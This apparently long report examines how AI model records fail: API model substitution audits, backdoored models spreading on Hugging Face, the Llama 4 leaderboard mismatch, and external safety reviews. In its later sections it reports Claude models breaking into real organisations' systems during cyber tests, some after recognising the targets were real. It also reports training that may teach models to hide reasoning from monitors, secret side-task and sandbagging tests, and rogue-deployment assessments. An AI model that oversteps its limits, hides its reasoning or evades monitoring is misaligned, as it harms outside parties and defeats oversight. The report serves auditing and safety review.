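If the supplier runs the assistant on its own servers, the hospital has no file to hash and may see only text. The provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, or switch models for an innocent reason such as heavy demand. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the question as a hypothesis test. If *P* gives the probability that the named model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q* gives the same probability for the service, the starting assumption is

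*H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x*

The auditor collects answers from the service, compares them with a trusted reference, and rejects the assumption that the service matches the reference if the difference is too large to be chance.

Cai and colleagues found that simple checks reveal little about which model a provider is running. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well, because the provider can put another name in the system prompt. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version, a copy with less precise weights that costs less to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

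Honest providers complicate the comparison because they run the same model at different temperatures, with different system prompts, or with penalties that discourage repetition. An honest service can therefore differ from any single reference. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit that allows for this. The auditor needs a copy of the named model's weights and uses it to score how surprising each answer is:

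*z = (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation*

Surprise is high when the named model would have given the words a low probability. An unusual temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor chooses the temperature at which the scores center on zero. An answer from another model may still stand out after that adjustment, and the auditor counts every answer with *z* above 3.

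The auditor sets the limit on high-scoring answers by running the named model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and counting how often its own answers score that high. In one of the four test settings, the limit was five in 200, so a sixth such answer would trigger an alarm.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from real APIs, including some from 26 ordinary endpoints (separate services) that offered either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, both open-weight models. They classed these endpoints as honest based on the providers' own information and a short test, so the experiment depends partly on records that nobody could fully check. In simulated audits of 200 requests, no honest endpoint set off a false alarm more than 6.9% of the time.

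Mei and colleagues then simulated providers that sent one request in ten to a substitute. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time. Two other published tests, which they adapted for comparison, detected none of the main substitutes at that rate. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

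The three weak results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model:

| Requests to Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Previous release, developer's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, fixed settings | 33% detected | 42% detected |
| Longer answers, default settings | 69% detected | 0% detected |

Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the first three figures to between 62% and 93%, but the last stayed at zero. In that last setting, the audit detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the requests went to the old release. This matters for a safety review because test results are misleading if one version runs under another's name. The simulations redirected no more than a quarter of requests, so they don't show whether a complete switch would be easier to detect.

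An alarm can also be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints secretly replace a tenth of their answers. In the setting with the highest false-alarm rate, the audit detected essentially every substitution, so it would flag all 50. If every honest endpoint had that same false-alarm rate, the audit would also flag about 66 of the other 950. Most honest endpoints had far lower rates, but a reviewer should still repeat the audit and ask the provider for an explanation before concluding anything.

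Repeating the audit won't help if an unusual configuration caused the alarm. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. This is a false alarm for a customer checking a bill, but it may be useful to a safety reviewer, because the added prompt is part of the system under review.

Outsiders can't use this audit on closed models because they don't have the weights. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a reseller's service with a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own. They repeatedly ask both to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models' choices are skewed even when they should be random, so one model might pick 7 far more often than another does. The auditor compares the two services' patterns of choices for each question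 and combines the results into one *p*-value.

The team tested this on 16 models, or 240 pairs of named model and substitute. They report high detection rates for complete substitution using five questions and 250 requests. For the four models they priced, they estimate that an audit costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. For some models, though, a small configuration change was enough to fail the test, so a failure doesn't show whether the model or its settings changed. A reseller that recognised the questions could also pass the test by sending them to the real model.

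The hospital could adapt this method by recording the assistant's choices on the day of its safety tests and asking the same questions every week. This would take little effort and might reveal an unannounced switch to another model. It might not reveal a round of training on 1,200 short answers, because such training could easily leave the assistant's colour choices unchanged. For stronger proof, Cai and colleagues point to trusted hardware on the provider's servers, but the provider would have to agree to install it.

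### How flagged models spread

When someone finds a fault in a model, everyone who uses a copy or a descendant needs to know. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how far such models spread, starting with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Some of these models can run hidden code when a program loads them, and others contain backdoors, which change the output when a certain trigger appears in the input.

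| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned children | 136 | 419 models |
| Public applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Some appearances of flagged models are harmless. The model that appears most often exists only for testing software, and hidden code in a file does nothing until a program loads the file. But in code that used 289 of the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues found 553 places where a program loaded one in a way that left the program exposed to the reported weakness.

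One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, has spread to 449 GitHub projects and 82 public applications, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those had moved to a safer file format, and the site's scanners had not examined most of the 24.

The warning appears only on the original model's page. A derived model's page names the model it was based on only if the uploader filled in the base-model field, and nobody verifies the entry. Nguyen and colleagues had to rely on that field to find descendants, so the true number is probably higher than 419. Users of the public applications may have no way to learn which model an application uses.

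Developers rarely seem to check the models they download. Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how code handles flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. When the code did test something before loading a model, the test was usually practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. Because the search covered only common patterns in code, it could have missed checks by a few careful developers and checks that an organisation makes outside the code.

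AI developers could copy better practices from ordinary software development, where package tools can store the hash of each component and warn developers about known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for AI models are missing or immature. Hugging Face recommends pinning a download to one saved state of a model's files, but doesn't require it. If the ward assistant's supplier downloads its base model by name alone, the model's owner could replace the file between two builds without the supplier noticing.

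Pinning would not have protected the developers who chose a flagged model, because the hash would have matched the file with the weakness. Likewise, a complete and accurate chain of attestations for the ward assistant could lead to a model that had learned from 1,200 short answers to skip the drug database. The hospital would know exactly which model it had, but would still need to ask it the 299 questions.

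## Cases in which the record was missing or wrong

The ward assistant and its faulty records are invented, but researchers and AI companies have reported real failures in all four kinds of record. A case report can show that a kind of failure happens and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed or unpublished. Companies also largely decide whether to report mistakes in their training or testing, and how much detail to give. A company with several published failures may keep worse records than its competitors, or it may have looked harder for failures and been more open about them.

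### Training data: COVID-19 imaging models

In 2020, researchers wrote hundreds of papers on models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans or predict how ill a patient will become. Many trained their models on public collections of images, which they described as showing people with and without the disease. The reported results were often excellent, with accuracy ranging from 88% to 99% in studies that applied two popular kinds of neural network to X-rays.

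A 2021 systematic review found that the images were often not what these descriptions suggested. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, with no assurance that each patient had COVID-19. Of the 62 papers the reviewers examined in detail, 16 used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as examples of patients without COVID-19, often without mentioning the children's ages. A model trained on these images and on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 could score well just by telling children from adults.

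Some collections also no longer had an accurate record of their sources. People had merged several datasets and republished the result under a new name, in one case without realising that one of the datasets already contained another. A team using such a collection could train and test a model on the same images while believing that they came from different sources. In one paper, researchers claimed to have tested their model on outside data, but that data included both collections they had used for training.

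The reviewers found these problems by comparing the papers with published checklists and looking into where the images came from. Of 320 relevant papers, 258 had already failed a screening stage that tested how well researchers had documented their methods. Among the 215 rejected deep learning papers, 61% didn't properly explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, 58% how they had prepared the images, and 49% how they had trained the model. Some of the rejected models may have worked well, but the reviewers had no way to tell, and they stressed that a rejection was not a judgment of a model's quality.

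In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Models trained on this mixture did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. They had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. Their estimates changed when the researchers swapped the small markers that show left and right between an image with COVID-19 and one without.

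Knowing which region the images came from would not have been enough to prevent this. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on images from a single part of Spain, and these models also did badly on outside images. They therefore call for researchers to routinely report details of the patients, hospitals and image processing, and warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there.

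The safety claim was that these models were accurate enough to help diagnose patients. The 2021 review concluded that none of the 62 papers described a model of potential clinical use. Because the review covered only papers, it doesn't show whether any hospital relied on a faulty model or any patient was harmed.

The reviewers advised researchers to save a copy of each public dataset they use or cite its exact version, and to report the patients' ages and sexes. These were only recommendations, and Erfan and colleagues' count of Hugging Face records showed that naming the data is still not routine in AI more widely.

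### Version: Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" and, a few lines later, invited readers to download Maverick.

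Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard to appeal to human voters, so it was a different model from the one people could download. The announcement was accurate if read closely, but easy to misread. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". However, readers were not told that the results didn't apply to the downloadable model.

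According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people who tried Llama 4 noticed that it behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that visitors had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

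The Decoder points out that neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally, so a drop of 30 places may reflect only a small gap in score. Style doesn't seem to explain all of the experimental version's success, because that version fell only to fifth when LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the mixed quality users reported came from services still adjusting their software to the new models, and he denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Some services may well have had such problems, but users couldn't distinguish their effects from those of a difference in the weights. If Meta had published a hash of the model on the leaderboard, anyone could have seen that it didn't match the hash of the download.

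The dispute didn't directly concern safety, since LMArena's visitors vote for the answer they prefer. The same mismatch would matter more in a safety test. In its announcement, Meta also reports that "Llama 4" refuses under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, but doesn't specify which Llama 4 model produced that result. Someone who downloaded Maverick would have to repeat the test to find out whether the figure applied to it. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the leaderboard score as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the results in the model card.

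A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on LMArena's main leaderboard and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that handle images. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone. A reviewer who received only the best-scoring version's safety results would have the same problem, so a version record should also include the number of other versions the developer tested.

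LMArena disputes parts of this criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the ranking of an experimental Maverick that Meta had not released. Cohere, an AI developer that has also tested unreleased models on the site, hosts a summary of the study, which warns that the ranked version is not guaranteed to match the one customers can use.

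After the dispute, LMArena said that it was changing its rules and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under its September 2025 policy, only generally available models can appear on the leaderboard. The April 2026 policy, published under the site's new name, Arena, adds that if a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays marked as preliminary until the site has collected enough new votes after the release. The released version is therefore tested separately, though a developer could still change the model behind the same name later.

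### Training history: graded chains of thought

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have people or other models read this text for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This works only if the text reflects what the model is going to do, and training can weaken that connection. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each of the model's attempts. Harmless-looking reasoning doesn't directly raise the score if the function receives only the finished work, but if it also receives the reasoning, training can favour such text regardless of what the model goes on to do.

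Suppose the hospital monitors the ward assistant's reasoning for plans to skip the drug database. If the supplier once trained the assistant with a grader that penalized any reasoning about skipping, the assistant may have learned either to look up every dose or to skip lookups without writing about it. The monitor would raise no alarm in either case, so the hospital needs the training history to judge how strongly the lack of alarms suggests that the assistant is checking doses.

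Anthropic generally avoids training its models against their chains of thought. In its *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026, a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

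The published record for Opus 4.6 was incomplete. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the model's system card disclosed an error that exposed chains of thought in under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training, but Anthropic had missed a separate and much larger error.

Anthropic reported the extent of the larger error but not how staff discovered it. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that a modest check, such as reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received, would probably have caught it. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that all 100 examples would be clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood also suggests an automated test that could cover far more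 episodes. It would change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the reward changed.

Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process to catch most such faults before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These figures are rough guesses, since Redwood acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It guesses that the error occurred because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning.

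Redwood's main criticism is that the problem happened repeatedly. Graders had also had access to the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood thinks the company should have reworked its process after the first technical error. It argues that if a developer can't be confident that training went to plan, outsiders can't trust the safety assessments that depend on it. It also argues that such mistakes will become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work. Redwood credits Anthropic with reporting the errors openly and doesn't regard them as typical of the company's safety work.

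The error affected a fairly narrow safety claim by Anthropic, that if Mythos Preview does complicated step-by-step thinking, the content will usually show up in the text. Anthropic already says that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. The company considers it plausible that the error made the model somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets, but it doesn't know whether the effect was significant.

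One test result is consistent with that worry. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors in general, so the rise may be unrelated to the error.

Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had the model learn from transcripts written by earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even an accurate record of Mythos Preview's own training would leave out that incentive, so a reviewer who wants to know whether training has shaped a model's reasoning may have to examine how models several generations back were trained.

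In the same risk report, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk for a model of this ability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

Redwood had contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which it praised for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping chains of thought out of the reward. OpenAI then found that it hadn't fully succeeded either. Redwood had based its praise partly on OpenAI's models openly describing bad intentions in their reasoning and on reports of staff working hard to avoid the problem, but this evidence couldn't replace a check of the training runs.

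OpenAI discovered its own error after building a system that automatically detects when graders have access to a model's reasoning. It scanned past training runs with the system and found that this had happened with some released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's investigation, which found no clear damage. Redwood largely agrees with OpenAI's analysis but points out what each piece of evidence can't rule out:

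| OpenAI's evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores | An effect too small to measure could still add up over a very long training run |
| A general score for how well monitors can use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant | The score might not register a rare change, such as no longer mentioning one kind of goal |
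| In separate experiments, mostly with more affected samples, several features of the reasoning did not change | Other features may be more sensitive to training |

OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the general score didn't change. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood gives a hypothetical example of its remaining worry. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. That would involve 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Even this share could matter in a very large training run, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its runs because the information is commercially sensitive.

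In that case, Redwood Research thinks a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging action. Developers would mainly lose an early sign that the model had a bad goal. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. Both numbers are personal judgements rather than measurements.

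Whether the investigation convinces readers depends on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood received an early draft, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But some statements rely on evidence that OpenAI hasn't shared, and Redwood says the post would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good. OpenAI's scanning system may stop the same fault from recurring, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the reasoning readable. A model can also inherit habits from earlier models' transcripts, and rewards for the final answer can affect the reasoning.

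### Deployment configuration: internet access during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer networks, partly in environments run by an outside company called Irregular. In some of these tests, the prompt stated that the model's surroundings were simulated and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

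Anthropic discovered the error after OpenAI reported on 21 July that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began to review records of its past tests and, after seeing signs of internet access, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and identified three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April, so the false description had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing the report had not detected the activity either.

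Anthropic counted six runs in 141,006, about 1 in 23,500, in which a model got into someone else's systems. This ratio doesn't measure how often the configuration was wrong, because other runs may have had the same open connection without a model getting into anyone else's systems. It also can't be applied to other developers, who may run different tests and set them up differently.

The false description undermined the claim that the tests were contained. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, so that it can measure what a model can do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly sealed off, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. A reviewer who checked the model's weights, version and training history would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the network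 connection.

The prompt also gave the models the same false picture that the staff had, which in STPA would be called a faulty process model. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal research model stopped, but only after breaking into a real system.

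Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches their developer's intentions). The false prompt supports that view, but the four Opus 4.7 runs count against it, because a model that continued after recognising a real target might also have continued if the prompt had described the network accurately. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it took its environment to be. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the newer model's better behaviour, because the three incidents involved different tasks and were not a controlled comparison.

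Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in and out of bounds. It plans to monitor test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models, and urged other developers to examine their own past tests.

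According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet before the tests began would also have helped reveal the problem sooner. A technician could start by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on either company's description of the network.

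## What outside reviewers were given and what they found

Anthropic and OpenAI found the errors in their own training and test records, and the public learned of them because the companies chose to report them. Outside reviewers who can read internal documents and question staff might catch such errors sooner. Since 2025, a few reviewers have published detailed accounts of what a developer gave them and what they concluded from it. Nobody has reviewed the same model with and without its internal records, so differences between two reviews may come from the reviewers or the developer rather than from how much the reviewers could see. But some accounts are specific enough to show which piece of information changed a reviewer's mind.

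### What reviewers usually receive

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessments of the most advanced models as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test a model early or in more depth, usually just by sending it prompts and reading the answers. The contracts were confidential and varied by evaluator. Companies' system cards sometimes left out the evaluators' methods or even their names. Developers frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them.

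Charnock and colleagues, who proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators, also list the information that a developer might disclose at each level. The main items are:

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics; subjects covered in fine-tuning | Share of the data that could help with both harmless and harmful work | Full breakdown; how staff selected and filtered the data; controlled searches of it |
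| Deployment configuration | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings; non-public settings for tools and data access | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Filter thresholds and measured performance | Direct access to the filters; safety training data |

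The lowest level here includes the system prompt, which the G7 list and the EU annexes omit. But even the highest level has no entry for a checkpoint identifier or a dated fine-tuning history. The hospital using the ward assistant could therefore receive everything in the right-hand column and still not know whether its 299-question test was run on the model now in use.

Time is often short as well. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may keep changing the model during the longer period, so the evaluators' results may describe a version too different from the one it releases.

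Brundage and colleagues also propose levels, but theirs describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the fourth they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. They consider the first level the peak of current practice and count a 2025 review by METR among the first to reach it. Three of the paper's contributors worked at METR, though the paper gives METR's review the lowest of the four ratings.

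### A checklist and a corrected answer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal decision about how autonomously Opus 4 could work.

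The public report leaves out some details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations. METR read both versions and agreed that the missing details were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models. It also confirmed that the public version marks every redaction where it occurs.

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist contains ten assumptions on which METR expected its conclusions to depend. The developer states whether it can confirm each one and adds a short explanation. The assumptions include:

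- No training has quietly reduced the model's abilities in the areas under review.
- The model has no surprising abilities or tools that METR hasn't heard about.
- The developer knows of no reason why the model's chain of thought would look more honest or harmless than it is. In particular, training never directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or cheating.
- Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have detected it.
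- METR's access is good enough to get results comparable to the best ones the developer has seen.

A risk report can omit a round of training and still contain no false statements, but a developer asked directly about that training has to confirm it, deny it, or admit that it doesn't know.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at its first answer. If avoiding such pressure wasn't a clear priority at Anthropic, as Redwood Research suspects, the staff who answered METR may not have known about the pressure.

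The correction affected one of METR's main objections. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding a deceptive motive, because the model would have had to work out how to hide the motive without any written reasoning. METR replied that the model could have learned during training not to write such thoughts down, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

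METR had few ways to check Anthropic's answers. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account didn't substantially conflict with the checklist. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It also couldn't publish the checklist answers, so readers can see the questions but not what Anthropic confirmed.

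Some objections remained because the risk report lacked detail. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have difficulty feigning weakness on complex tasks because the company had put much effort into training it for reliability. Anthropic didn't describe that training, and METR pointed out that the argument would be weaker if the training had covered only short tasks. Anthropic also didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of poisoning a future model's training data. METR noted that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and that current models might be capable of such sabotage if there were none.

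An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by revising its report or answering questions.

The hospital could copy this method with little effort. It could ask the ward assistant's supplier to confirm that nobody has trained the model since the safety tests, and then ask how the supplier knows. It should also ask which checkpoint the answers describe, a question METR's checklist doesn't include.

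### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

METR reviewed two versions of a later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) first covered the version METR received on 11 February. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft comments, and METR then reviewed the 3 March version. METR published both reviews, and in a short post METR (2026) recommends the first because it covers the report as originally received.

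For these reviews, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, as well as another internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's opinion of the main claims barely changed between the two versions:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
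| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second review, but the evidence may not have improved by that much. A developer can settle an objection by supplying a missing result, explaining a step in its argument, or deleting the disputed sentence. METR doesn't explain what Anthropic did about each of the eight, but it published both reviews, so readers can at least see what the objections were.

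Private information sometimes reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR at first considered the report's disclosure about the scan significantly incomplete. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic shared more results. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those.

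In other private answers, Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of secret side tasks, were flawed and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to do such tasks and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Training records most clearly affected how METR weighed evidence from the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that dangerous goals were very unlikely. After learning how the scale and training had changed, and considering its own test results, METR decided that it couldn't draw strong reassurance from Opus 4.5's behaviour. Readers can't judge this decision for themselves, and METR reworded the passage during Anthropic's pre-publication check to reveal less about the changes.

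METR made at least one finding without inside access. The risk report stated that none of 16 staff members surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the published system card, which showed that five had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR suspects the follow-up may have pressured them, but couldn't tell how much.

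On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed an error that had given reward code access to Opus 4.6's reasoning. Neither review mentions this error. If Anthropic's staff hadn't noticed it when they answered METR's questions, even honest and complete answers couldn't have revealed it.

METR also says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence helps in judging the model, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release it.

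### A safety case reviewed from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people who had much less help. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. In the safety case, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. That would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and DeepMind concludes from its tests that the model lacks these abilities.

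Many of the findings concern missing records. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and filters. The safety case covers "internal deployment", but they found no full account of which teams would use the model or for what, and they didn't know whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also had no access to the analyses of hazards, risks and safety requirements that normally support a safety case, if DeepMind has them.

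The reviewers couldn't tell from outside whether work was missing or just unpublished, which limits what the review can show about DeepMind's safety work. They also didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. METR could settle several of its doubts by writing to Anthropic, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case spent time reconstructing what was missing. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the documents.

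The reviewers could still challenge the argument itself. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad software release in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither required stealth, which weakens the claim that severe harm requires it. However, the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but they don't show how likely a misaligned model would be to make one.

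The reviewers also want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities that the developer will be trying to add, since situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful. The ward assistant's weekly alert for skipped lookups could serve as such a criterion if the hospital committed in advance to withdrawing its claim whenever the alert went off.

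Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report lists conditions under which its conclusions also apply to other models in the near future. METR objected that the list omits the 2025 report's condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage. METR repeated the objection in its second review.

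### Four developers, on negotiated terms

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined the use of AI agents inside companies rather than a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

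METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

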